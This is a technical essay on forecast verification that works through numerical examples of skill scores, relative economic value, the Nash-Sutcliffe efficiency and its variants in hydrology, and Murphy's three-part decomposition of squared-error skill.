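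A weather model takes an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and calculates how the atmosphere will develop. The estimate comes from incomplete and noisy measurements, and small errors in it grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a flawless model would drift away from the real weather. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of simulations from different starting states that are all compatible with the measurements. The best result they could hope for is the correct distribution of outcomes given those measurements. Wheatcroft calls this a perfect probabilistic forecast, and it is the same as the ideal probability forecast.

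Wheatcroft extends the argument to fields that rely on statistical models. Someone who knew the dynamics of the world and its exact present state could in theory forecast the result of a football match with certainty. When observations are imperfect, the best forecast is again a probability.

Forecasters usually can't control measurement errors, but an ordinary skill score counts the resulting loss as room for improvement, even when the forecasts are already as informative as they can be. Wheatcroft considers the score rescaled by the perfect probabilistic forecast more useful but says that this score is never available in practice. Calculating the perfect forecast's expected loss requires the true distribution, and anyone who had that distribution could issue it as the forecast.

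This is a good reason not to read a skill of 0.6 as 60% of what forecasters could achieve. Still, any model's long-run skill is a lower bound on the best skill achievable with the same information.

### The logarithmic score and the meaning of a difference

Wheatcroft lists the optimal values of two losses, assuming that the forecaster knows the outcome:

| Loss | Probability of a discrete outcome | Density for a continuous outcome |
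|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0 | −∞ |
| Brier score | 0 | not applicable |

The original table gives the optimal logarithmic score for densities as ∞, but Wheatcroft defines the score so that lower is better, so the optimum is −∞. With base-2 logarithms, a normal density centred on the outcome scores 1.33 if its standard deviation is 1, −2.00 if it is 0.1 and −5.32 if it is 0.01. Narrowing the density further lowers the score without limit.

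The expected loss of the ideal forecast, by contrast, is usually finite. Catt shows that the largest possible gain in expected logarithmic score, compared with forecasting the overall distribution of outcomes, is the mutual information between the outcome and the available data, which measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the outcome. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, it is 0.5 bits, where bits are the units of the base-2 score. A model that gained 0.4 bits would have achieved 80% of the possible gain. Changing the outcome's unit of measurement would not affect this percentage, because it shifts all the scores by the same amount. The difficulty is again that forecasters have to estimate the mutual information outside simulations.

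Wheatcroft's other objection is that the skill form destroys information. If a model's average base-2 score is 1 bit lower than the reference's, the model gives the actual outcome twice as much probability, in the sense of a geometric mean. A difference of 3 bits means eight times as much. The skill score hides this:

| Reference's score | Model's score | Skill | Probability on the outcome, relative to the reference |
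|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 6 bits | 3 bits | 0.5 | 8 times |
| 6 bits | 5 bits | 0.17 | 2 times |

The skill alone is not enough to work out the last column. Wheatcroft is less critical of skill based on mean absolute error. If the reference has an average error of 4 and the model 3, the skill of 0.25 means the average distance between forecast and outcome is 25% smaller. MSEs of 4 and 3 also give a skill of 0.25, but a 25% reduction in squared distance is harder to picture. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between the two average scores, which also avoids a small-sample bias in the skill score.

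For the logarithmic score, this advice is sound. Other losses lack such a convenient interpretation, so dividing by the reference's loss still helps. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, tracks its progress with skill based on the continuous ranked probability score. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* shows the forecast range at which this skill drops below 25% in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. If that point moves from day 8 to day 9, forecasts have gained a day, and we can measure that gain without knowing the best possible skill.

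The skill form therefore still shows what share of the reference's loss a model removes, provided a perfect forecast has zero loss. It does not show how much of the remaining loss any model could remove. If authors also report the reference's loss, readers can recover the difference, which avoids most of Wheatcroft's second objection.

### Relative economic value

In some applications, even a user with perfect forecasts incurs a loss. Suppose that frost does 10 of damage to an unprotected crop, that protecting the crop costs 2 per night, and that frost occurs on 30% of nights. Without a forecast, the grower can protect every night for 2 or never protect and lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 per night on average. The reference loss is the smaller of these, 2. With perfect forecasts, the grower would protect only on frosty nights and pay 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 per night on average, so the optimal loss is 0.6.

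Now suppose that over 100 nights a forecaster correctly predicts 25 frosts, misses 5 and gives 15 false alarms. The grower protects on 40 nights and suffers damage on 5, at a total cost of 40 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 130, or 1.3 a night. The skill is

(1.3 − 2) / (0.6 − 2) = 0.7/1.4 = 0.5

The forecasts save half of what perfect forecasts would save. The simplified form gives 1 − 1.3/2 = 0.35, which is wrong because it assumes that a perfect forecast would reduce the loss from frost to zero.

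Meteorologists call this score relative economic value. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, shows that it depends on the user as well as the forecasts, through the cost-loss ratio, the cost of protection divided by the damage it prevents. The same 100 forecasts have very different values for different growers, all of whom stand to lose 10:

| Cost of protection | Reference expense | Forecast expense | Perfect expense | Value | Simplified form |
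|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.1 | −0.33 | −0.10 |

Value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, here 0.3. Richardson notes that this maximum equals the Peirce score, which for these forecasts is 25/30 − 15/70 = 0.62. The grower who pays 7 for protection would do better never to protect than to follow the forecasts.

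With probability forecasts, each user can choose how likely the event must be before taking action. If the probabilities are reliable, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, the best threshold is the user's own cost-loss ratio. This leads to an answer to another of Wheatcroft's points, that a change in the Brier score does not correspond to a proportional change in usefulness in any conceivable way. Richardson describes a case in which it does. Let the damage be 1 for every user, and let their protection costs be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast probability is p, users whose cost is below p protect themselves, at an average cost of p²/2 over the whole group. The others, a share of 1 − p, suffer the damage if the event happens. With y equal to 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, the average expense is

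p²/2 + y(1 − p) = (p − y)²/2 + y/2

This is half the Brier score plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Neither the halving nor the added term affects the general skill formula, so the value of the forecasts to the whole group equals their Brier skill score.

Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread so evenly. Richardson cites ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. He also examines ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. The Brier skill of these forecasts was only 0.06, but users with the most suitable cost-loss ratio got a value of about 0.6.

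Developers of AI weather models still use the measure. *GenCast* (2023), on ensemble forecasts for the days ahead, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on extreme rain over the next six hours, both set climatology at 0 and a perfect forecast at 1. *MW-Nowcast* tries every attainable probability threshold and reports the highest value, so its results apply to users who already know the best threshold.

*Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) describes the user at the top of this scale as "omniscient". When the outcome is uncertain, a value of 1 is therefore as unattainable as a Brier skill of 1. If the chance of rain is always 0.3 or 0.7, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 gets a value of at most 0.4 in the long run. A user with a ratio of 0.2 gets no value from even the ideal forecaster, because both probabilities are above 0.2 and the user protects every day with or without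 the forecast.

### Estimating an attainable ceiling

Hydrologists have tried to replace the perfect forecast with a more realistic standard. Seibert, Vis and colleagues (2018), in *How good is good in hydrological modelling?*, proposed judging a model against an upper and a lower benchmark, both from simple models of the same catchment (the area that drains into a river). These models use the same imperfect measurements of rain and river flow, so the benchmarks partly account for errors in the data.

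Seibert, Vis and Pool (2026), in *Setting the Bar*, calculated such benchmarks for more than 6,000 catchments in 13 datasets. They used the HBV model, which represents snow, soil and groundwater as connected stores and has 13 adjustable parameters. For the upper benchmark, they tuned the parameters to each catchment ten times and kept the best result. For the lower one, they averaged the flows from 1,000 runs with random parameters. The median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.75 for the upper benchmark and 0.47 for the lower. In a catchment with these benchmarks, a model with an efficiency of 0.60 would be (0.60 − 0.47)/(0.75 − 0.47) = 46% of the way from the lower to the upper.

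The upper benchmark was below 0.43 in a tenth of the catchments and above 0.87 in another tenth. It tended to be higher in wet regions, where rainfall largely determines the flow. An efficiency of 0.6 could therefore be excellent on one river and disappointing on another.

However, the upper benchmark is only the best fit of one model, and another model can exceed it. It is also not strictly a forecast, because the researchers tuned HBV to the same flows they scored it on. Rescaling becomes unstable when the benchmarks are close together. If they are 0.76 and 0.78, a model with an efficiency of 0.82 gets a rescaled score of 3. Seibert and colleagues warn about such cases. They say two high benchmarks mean almost any model will simulate the river well, while two low ones suggest bad data or an unsuitable benchmark model.

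Climate scientists often use the forecasting model to estimate an upper limit on forecast skill. They treat one simulation in an ensemble as the real outcome and measure how well the other simulations predict it. The result is called potential predictability, and *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) uses a version of it as an upper bound on how far ahead a model can forecast.

*Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019) rejects the term as misleading, because models often achieve skill well above the supposed upper bound. The best-known case is the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that affects European winters. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) estimated the ratio of predictable signal to unpredictable noise at 1.73 in the observations and 0.21 in a seasonal forecasting model. These estimates are very uncertain,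 but the analysis gives a very high probability that the signal is weaker in the model than in reality. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) describes the general pattern as models predicting reality better than they predict themselves.

The rain example shows how this can happen. Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, compare the skill that a forecast would have if its own probabilities were true with the skill it could achieve after recalibration. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the true frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecaster states it. With true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the Brier skills are:

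| Stated probabilities | Skill if they were true | Actual skill | Skill after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who says 0.4 or 0.6 is underconfident. Treating those probabilities as true would give a ceiling of 0.04, a third of the forecaster's actual skill. Doing the same for the overconfident forecaster in the first row would give a ceiling of 0.36, more than twice the true value. A ceiling calculated from a model's own probabilities is therefore reliable only if those probabilities are. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, Bröcker and Bach found that different statistics did not agree clearly on whether the paradox was present.

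Recalibration gives the right ceiling in every row of the table. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that a recalibrated forecast has the best average score possible with the information in the original forecast. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the true frequencies from past cases, which is difficult when they have few cases for each stated probability. Recalibration also can't show how much other data might improve the forecast. In the rain example, it would put the ceiling at 0.16, even though a pressure reading could raise it to 0.32.

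## The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency as a special case

The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is the skill score with squared error as the loss and the mean of the test observations as the reference. Hydrologists mostly apply it to simulations, in which they feed a model past rainfall and compare the flow it calculates with the flow measured at a gauge.

### Deriving the formula

A perfect forecast has a squared error of zero, so the simplified form applies, and the NSE is one minus the loss ratio. For test observations y₁ to yₙ with mean ȳ, the model's realised loss is the average of (z − y)² and the reference's is the average of (ȳ − y)². Both averages divide by n, which cancels:

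NSE = 1 − [(z₁ − y₁)² + … + (zₙ − yₙ)²] / [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (yₙ − ȳ)²]

For the stream model, this is 1 − 9/40, the same 0.775 as before.

The reference's MSE equals the variance of the test observations if the variance is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by n. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead, which gives a variance of 10 for the stream and an incorrect NSE of 0.82. Because of this link with the variance, an NSE of 0.75 means that the root mean squared error is half the standard deviation of the observed flow.

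### What Nash and Sutcliffe proposed, and how it spread

J. E. Nash and J. V. Sutcliffe introduced the measure in *River flow forecasting through conceptual models part I* (1970). A conceptual model represents a catchment as a few simplified stores of water, and its builder must decide which stores to include and how quickly each one drains. Nash and Sutcliffe argued that such models should be developed and tested systematically, so they needed a way to measure how closely the calculated flow matched the observed flow.

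Nash and Sutcliffe took the idea from linear regression. According to *A signal-processing-based interpretation of the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency* (Duc and Sawada, 2023), they called the sum of squared deviations from the mean the "initial variance" and the sum of squared errors the "residual variance". They also noted the analogy with R², the coefficient of determination. On this reading, the NSE is the share of the initial variance that the model accounts for. For the stream, the initial variance is 40 and the residual variance is 9, so the model accounts for 31/40, or 77.5%. Hydrologists only later began to read the NSE as a skill score, with the mean as a competing forecast. Both readings give the same number, but in the regression reading the mean is only used to measure how much the flow varies, not as a forecast.

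Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, trace how the measure became dominant. Growing computing power led to more hydrological models and more ways of scoring them, so the field needed to agree on a few. In 1990 a committee recommended the NSE and two other measures. One of the main developers of SWAT, the Soil and Water Assessment Tool, then adopted only the NSE, whose position was secured when SWAT became one of the most widely used hydrological models. Melsen and colleagues conclude that the NSE is dominant more because of tradition than because anyone has shown it to be technically better. This conclusion doesn't settle whether another measure would have served hydrologists better.

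Researchers disagree about how widely the NSE is used outside hydrology. Melsen, Puy and Saltelli (2024), in *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models*, report from a bibliometric analysis that it does not appear in adjacent research fields. Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When Are Models Useful?*, counts about 28,000 Google Scholar citations of the 1970 paper, lists uses in atmospheric science, statistics and data science, and calls the measure one of hydrology's rare exports. These examples do not show that the NSE is standard in those fields. However, a search for the name misses much of the formula's use, because weather forecasters call it an MSE skill score and machine-learning software often reports it as R².

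### A reference nobody could have issued

Schaefli and Gupta (2007) define the reference as the mean observed flow over the entire simulation period. That mean is known only after the period ends, so a forecaster issuing a constant forecast for the stream would have had to use the mean of the earlier record, which was 5.

The test mean is the hardest constant to beat. The proof that Tyralis and Papacharalampous give for expected squared error carries over to a test set, with the test mean ȳ in place of the true mean and the average over the test days in place of the expected value. For any constant forecast c,

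MSE of c = variance of the test observations + (c − ȳ)²

The extra term is zero only when c equals the test mean. When c is the earlier mean, the term is (5 − 6)² = 1, so the reference MSE rises from 8 to 9 and the stream model's skill rises to 1 − 1.8/9 = 0.8.

| Constant forecast | Its MSE | Its own NSE | Stream model's skill against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (test mean) | 8 | 0 | 0.775 |
| 5 (earlier mean) | 9 | −0.125 | 0.800 |
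| 4 | 12 | −0.5 | 0.850 |
| 10 | 24 | −2 | 0.925 |

This matters more when the two means are far apart relative to the spread of the test observations. If the means are one standard deviation apart, the reference MSE doubles, and a model with an NSE of 0 has a skill of 0.5 against the earlier mean. A gap that large is unlikely when a long test follows a long record in a stable climate, but much more likely when the test covers one dry summer.

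A slightly negative NSE is therefore weak evidence that a model is useless. On the stream, a model with an MSE of 8.5 would have an NSE of −0.06, but it would still have a skill of 0.06 against the only constant that a forecaster could have justified in advance. A positive NSE is also a modest achievement, because forecasts that change from day to day can easily beat the best constant. Persistence has an NSE of 0.5 on the stream, and the average for the time of year may also do well on a river with a strong yearly cycle.

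Duc and Sawada report that several hydrologists have proposed seasonal or long-term means as the reference for this reason. Legates and McCabe, who had raised the problem in 1999, showed in 2012 that the right choice depends on the type of river, and they advised keeping the original. Their advice makes sense for simulations of past flow, where the variance is a convenient benchmark because it requires no earlier data. It is harder to defend for real forecasts, because a reference that uses future data understates a model's skill by an amount that varies from test to test.

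Duc and Sawada try to do without the reference forecast. They treat a simulation as the observed flow plus noise. The NSE is then one minus the average squared noise divided by the variance of the observations, and it is zero when the two are equal. This explains a score of zero without a reference, but it assumes that the noise is unrelated to the observed flow, so the simulated flow must vary more than the observed flow. Many simulations vary less, so Duc and Sawada derive an extended NSE that also allows for a model that stretches or shrinks the observed variation. Under this version, the observed mean is the worst possible simulation, whereas the ordinary NSE gives it a 0, a higher score than it gives many models that follow a river's rises and falls badly.

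### The coefficient of determination and the squared correlation

People often use R² for both the coefficient of determination and the squared correlation, and some use it for the NSE as well. On the stream data, the squared correlation is much higher than the NSE. The forecasts 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 have a mean of 7, and their squared deviations from that mean add up to 40, as do the squared deviations of the observations from their own mean. The products of the paired deviations add up to 38. The correlation r is therefore 38/√(40 × 40) = 0.95, and its square is 0.9025, compared with an NSE of 0.775.

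The squared correlation is higher because it excludes any error that a straight-line adjustment could remove. The best adjustment for these five days replaces each forecast z with 0.95z − 0.65. The adjusted forecasts are 3.15, 4.10, 5.05, 6.95 and 10.75, with an MSE of 0.78 and an NSE of 1 − 0.78/8 = 0.9025. In general, r² is the NSE that a model would have after the best straight-line adjustment on the test data themselves, so the NSE cannot exceed r². Most of the gap here comes from the forecasts being 1 too high on average. Allan Murphy derived how this kind of bias, the correlation and the spread of the forecasts combine in the score.

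The adjustment can hide very bad forecasts. A model that forecast 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for the stream would show the flow falling all week while the real flow rose. Its correlation would be −1, so its squared correlation would be a perfect 1, but its NSE would be 1 − 32/8 = −3.

The coefficient of determination has the same formula as the NSE, one minus the sum of squared errors over the sum of squared deviations. The usual difference is where people calculate it. In regression, they use the data to which they fitted the model, and there it equals r² if they used least squares and the model has an intercept. Let ŷ be a fitted value and e = y − ŷ its error. Least squares chooses the intercept so that the errors add up to zero, and the other coefficients so that the errors are uncorrelated with the fitted values. If either condition failed, changing a coefficient would reduce the squared error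 further. The variance of the observations is then the sum of two parts,

Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(e)

and since the errors average zero, Var(e) is the MSE. Dividing by Var(y) shows that the NSE equals Var(ŷ)/Var(y). The squared correlation is also Var(ŷ)/Var(y), because the covariance of y and ŷ is just Var(ŷ) when e is uncorrelated with ŷ. All three measures therefore agree, and they lie between 0 and 1. For the adjusted stream forecasts, all three are 0.9025.

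Neither condition has to hold on new data. Suppose that over the next five days the stream model forecasts 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the observed flows are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The forecasts are already too low, and the adjustment from the first week lowers them further, to 3.15, 4.10, 5.05, 6.00 and 6.95. The adjusted forecasts have an MSE of 3.81, against a variance of 2, so the NSE is −0.90, even though the squared correlation is exactly 1. Without the adjustment, every forecast would have been 1 too low and the NSE would have been 0.5.

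An R² reported for a new test set could be the squared correlation or the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, so it is ambiguous unless the author gives the formula. A negative value rules out the squared correlation, but a value of 0.9 could be either.

### Extending the coefficient to other losses

Squared error suits forecasts of the mean. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, extend the coefficient of determination to forecasts of other quantities, such as the median or the flow that a river has only a 10% chance of exceeding. They split the realised loss S̄ into

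S̄ = MCB − DSC + UNC

UNC, for uncertainty, is the realised loss of the best constant forecast. MCB, for miscalibration, is the loss that recalibrating the forecasts would remove. DSC, for discrimination, is how far the recalibrated forecasts improve on the constant. Their universal coefficient of determination is

R* = (DSC − MCB) / UNC

Rearranging the split gives DSC − MCB = UNC − S̄, so R* = 1 − S̄/UNC. This is the simplified skill score with the best constant as the reference. Under squared error, the best constant is the mean, and R* has the same formula as the NSE.

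Gneiting and Resin recalibrate with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting values that never fall as the forecast rises. The stream model puts the five days in the right order, so the recalibrated forecasts equal the observations. MCB is then 1.8, DSC is 8 and UNC is 8, so R* is again 6.2/8 = 0.775. Five days are far too few to conclude that recalibration would make the model perfect, but this doesn't affect R*, because any overestimate of DSC adds the same amount to MCB.

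Suppose the five forecasts were meant as the flow with a 10% chance of being exceeded. A consistent loss for this quantity is 0.9 per unit when the flow is above the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it is below. The best constant for the five observations is 10, with an average loss of 0.4. The stream forecasts are never too low, and their overestimates add up to 5, so their average loss is 0.1 × 5/5 = 0.1 and R* is 0.75. With this loss, R* equals R¹, a measure statisticians already use for quantile regression. For the median, R¹ is the skill in mean absolute error against a constant median. This skill is 0.583 for the stream.

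Gneiting and Resin propose R* for the data used to fit the model, where it lies between 0 and 1 under modest conditions. On new data it can be negative, and its reference has the same drawback as the NSE's, because the best constant can be calculated only from the test observations.

### Constant and nearly constant flows

If all test observations are equal, as on a stream that stays dry throughout the test, their variance is zero and the NSE is undefined. Tyralis and Papacharalampous exclude such series from their definition. Their definition still includes nearly constant series, where a tiny change in the data can greatly change the score. In the table, a model forecasts 6.2 every day for a spring-fed stream, and the gauge reads to the nearest 0.1.

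| Observations | Variance | Model's MSE | NSE | With 0.1 added to the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 6.0 | 0.0040 | 0.044 | −10 | 0.58 |
| 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 5.9, 6.0 | 0.0016 | 0.050 | −30.25 | 0.51 |
| 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 0 | 0.040 | undefined | 0.60 |

The first two rows differ on a single day by the smallest change the gauge can show, yet the NSE falls from −10 to about −30, while the MSE hardly changes. A typical error of 0.2 may not matter to anyone who uses the water, and on the original stream it would give an NSE of 0.995.

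Tyralis and Papacharalampous write the loss ratio as the sum of squared errors times a weight, which is one divided by the sum of squared deviations. The weight is 1/40 = 0.025 for the original stream and 1/0.02 = 50 for the first row of the table, so an error of the same size counts 2,000 times as much on the spring-fed stream. Their theory requires certain averages involving this weight to be finite, a condition that can fail even when the observations are practically never all equal. For example, if a test consists of three or fewer independent observations from a normal distribution, the expected loss ratio of any constant forecast is infinite.

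The usual remedy, common when one model learns from many rivers at once, is to add a small constant k to the denominator:

S = 1 − MSE/(variance + k)

The last column of the table shows the scores for k = 0.1. They are stable, and even the constant series has a score. On the original stream, the score changes negligibly, from 0.775 to 0.778.

But the test mean, which is the reference, no longer scores 0. It scores k/(variance + k), which is 0.01 on the original stream and 0.96 in the first row of the table. The model that forecasts 6.2 gets 0.58 in that row and looks skilful, although its MSE is 11 times that of the mean. Adding k to the numerator as well would return the mean to 0, but a perfect forecast would then score only 0.04 in that row. No constant can keep the reference at 0 and a perfect forecast at 1, because on a flat series the two have almost the same loss. The constant also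 has units, so 0.1 for flows in cubic metres per second becomes 100,000 for flows in litres per second, and someone who forgets to convert it gets a different score.

A score of zero no longer corresponds to predicting the mean flow, but this does little harm in training, where the aim is only to keep a few rivers with nearly constant flow from dominating the fit. When reporting results for such a river, it is clearer to give the MSE and say that the NSE is uninformative.

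Dividing by the variance affects scores for ordinary rivers too. An MSE of 1.8 gives an NSE of 0.775 when the variance is 8 and 0.98 when it is 80. Duc and Sawada warn against concluding from such scores that a model works better in one flow regime than another, because high scores are easy to get when the flow varies strongly. Williams went further in a 2025 article titled "Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE", arguing that the NSE confounds accuracy with the variability of the flow. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, accept that this concern is valid. But every skill score divides by some measure of the task's difficulty, and the variance is a poor one mainly where much of the variation is easy to predict, as with a regular snowmelt flood each spring. Reporting the MSE or its square root next to the NSE shows readers the size of the error as well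 as the skill score.

### Koutsoyiannis's defence and extension

Koutsoyiannis considers the NSE still the best single measure of whether a model is appropriate, and sees it as part of a hydrological culture of testing models against reality before using them. The argument is that the NSE follows directly from the expected squared error and the variance, and that it penalises bias, which correlation misses. Its main rival, the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), combines three separate comparisons:

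KGE = 1 − √[(1 − r)² + (1 − α)² + (1 − β)²]

Here α is the standard deviation of the simulated flow divided by that of the observed flow, and β is the simulated mean divided by the observed mean. Koutsoyiannis describes the combination as heuristic and objects most strongly to β, which is infinite or undefined when the observed mean is zero. This is the case for any series of departures from an average.

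The objection holds for less extreme cases too. The stream data have r = 0.95, α = 1 and β = 7/6, so the KGE is 0.83. If the same numbers were water levels and a surveyor moved the zero mark of the gauge down by 100, β would be 107/106 and the KGE would rise to 0.95 with no change in the errors. The NSE would stay at 0.775. This is less of a problem for river flow, which has a natural zero.

The KGE also lacks an obvious zero point. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Technical note*, describe studies that treat negative KGE values as bad and positive ones as good, by analogy with the NSE. A constant forecast of the mean flow has α = 0 and β = 1. With r taken as 0, its KGE is 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41, so a model with a negative KGE can still score better than the mean flow.

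Koutsoyiannis's further complaint, that the KGE is less sensitive than the NSE, is weaker. When a simulation has no bias and perfect correlation but too little variation, its KGE equals 1 − √(1 − NSE). The same formula converts MSE skill to root-MSE skill, and it compresses the scale without changing how the models rank.

The defence comes with a reservation. The NSE uses only means, variances and correlation, and these say little about the extremes of a lopsided quantity such as river flow. Higher powers of the errors would capture the extremes, but estimates of them from ordinary amounts of data are very unreliable. Koutsoyiannis instead uses "knowable moments", or K-moments. The upper K-moment of order p is the expected value of the largest of p independent draws, and the lower one is the expected value of the smallest. Half the gap between them measures spread. The K-explained variation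 of order p is

KEVₚ = 1 − (spread of the errors)/(spread of the observations)

For order 2, the spread is half the average distance between two draws. Pairs of observations on the stream differ by 4 on average and pairs of errors by 1.2, which gives 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.70. Higher orders give more weight to the extremes. At order 5, the score depends on the ranges of the five values, 2 for the errors and 8 for the observations, which gives 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

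These scores ignore bias, because adding the same amount to every error leaves the distances unchanged. Koutsoyiannis therefore measures bias separately and also offers a combined score. For the stream model, the combined score is 0.54, close to the root-MSE skill of 0.526. For normally distributed data, the two scores differ only in that the combined score gives squared bias π/2 times as much weight. The higher orders provide the new information, but they require records longer than five days. As with any choice of loss, the forecaster should choose the order in advance.

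Koutsoyiannis also recommends scoring transformed flows. In a constructed series of 1,000 values with frequent high peaks, a smooth simulation had an NSE of only 0.022. After a transformation that leaves small values nearly unchanged and compresses large ones like a logarithm, the NSE was 0.504. The higher score is informative because the simulation followed the rises and falls of the series, though it missed the height of the peaks. But Koutsoyiannis tuned the transformation's three parameters on the same series to improve a related score. The transformation also reduces the weight of errors at the peaks, which matter for flood planning.

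The real-world test compares precipitation in 37 climate models with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1940 to 2023. The models' yearly values had an average correlation with ERA5 of 0.31 in the northern hemisphere and 0.11 in the southern. Even with the bias removed, the explained variance of the yearly values was negative for most models. Some did better on eight-year averages, but with the bias included the NSE was strongly negative, and Koutsoyiannis concludes that the models are of no use for hydrology.

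The scores support a narrower conclusion. Such simulations do not start from the observed weather of 1940, so there is no reason to expect them to reproduce which years were wet, and the eight-year comparison uses only ten values. The bias is a fault, but a constant bias is the easiest error to correct. Duc and Sawada give the example of two simulations with an NSE of 0, one that is always too high by the same amount and one that contains only random noise. Subtracting a constant makes the first one perfect but does not improve the second.

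## Murphy's account of skill and the parts of a squared-error skill score

In 1988 Allan Murphy split a squared-error skill score into three parts, one for the correlation between forecasts and observations, one for how strongly the forecasts vary, and one for their average bias. The parts can be used to tell a constant bias from random noise when both give the same skill. This work was part of Murphy's longer effort to define what makes a forecast good.

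### Skill, accuracy, association and value

In a 1993 essay, Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It is consistent if it matches the forecaster's best judgement, it has quality if it matches what happens, and it has value if it helps someone make a better decision. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists that maintains a guide to verification methods, lists nine attributes of quality from the essay. Three of these are accuracy, which is the level of agreement between forecasts and outcomes, association, which is the strength of the linear relationship between them, and skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast.

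For the stream model, the MSE of 1.8 measures accuracy, the correlation of 0.95 measures association, and the score of 0.775 measures skill against the test mean. Each can change without the others. Using persistence as the reference would change the skill to 0.55 but leave the accuracy and association the same. Adding 10 to every forecast would leave the correlation at 0.95 but raise the MSE to 121.8 and lower the skill against the test mean to −14.2.

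Value also depends on the user, as it did for the growers facing frost. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but of little use to anyone, and it has almost no skill because climatology gives the same forecast. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong places scores badly on most measures, but it may still help a forecaster write a good public forecast.

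A skill score measures any improvement over the reference, so the working group is too generous in describing skill as the increase in accuracy due purely to the "smarts" of the forecasting system. If the reference is a constant, a model can gain skill just by predicting higher flows in spring than in autumn.

Murphy's main papers on skill span more than two decades. In 1973 he split the Brier score into parts and examined how a skill score can encourage forecasters to hedge, or report something other than what they believe. In 1985 he and Daan connected the choice of evaluation measure to the forecaster's directive. In 1988 he split squared-error skill into three parts, and *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) applied this split to weather maps. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy,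 1992) drew attention to an old, neglected finding that a combination of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either. In 1996 he published a history of Finley's tornado forecasts.

### Reliability and resolution

The 1973 split of the Brier score has the same form as Gneiting and Resin's split into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Murphy grouped the forecasts by their stated probability. Reliability, which corresponds to miscalibration, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened on those occasions. Resolution, which corresponds to discrimination, is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of the event. With a constant forecast of the overall frequency as the reference, uncertainty is the reference's Brier score and

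Brier skill = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

For the forecaster who says 0.2 or 0.8 when the true chance of rain is 0.3 or 0.7, reliability is 0.1² = 0.01, resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.25, which gives the skill of 0.12 found earlier.

This method needs many cases for each stated probability, which is impractical for river flow or temperature because hardly any two forecasts are the same. The 1988 split needs only two means, two standard deviations and a correlation.

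### Deriving the three parts

Let z̄ and ȳ be the means of the forecasts and the observations, s_z and s_y their standard deviations (calculated by dividing by n), and r their correlation. Each error is the sum of the average bias and a difference between two deviations:

z − y = (z̄ − ȳ) + [(z − z̄) − (y − ȳ)]

Now square both sides and average over the test set. The cross term drops out because the deviations average to zero. The square of the bracket averages to s_z² + s_y² − 2r·s_z·s_y, because the average product of the two deviations is the covariance, r·s_z·s_y. This gives

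MSE = (z̄ − ȳ)² + s_z² + s_y² − 2r·s_z·s_y

The reference, a constant forecast of ȳ, has an MSE of s_y². As in the Kling-Gupta efficiency, α is s_z/s_y. Dividing the MSE by s_y² and subtracting the result from 1 gives

S = 2rα − α² − (z̄ − ȳ)²/s_y²

Finally, 2rα − α² equals r² − (r − α)², so

S = r² − (r − α)² − (z̄ − ȳ)²/s_y²

For the stream model, r is 0.95, α is 1, the average bias is 1 and the variance of the observations is 8. The skill is therefore

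0.9025 − 0.0025 − 0.125 = 0.775

Multiplying these parts by the variance converts them back into squared error. The average bias accounts for 1.00 of the model's MSE of 1.8, the mismatch between r and α for 0.02, and imperfect correlation for the remaining 0.78.

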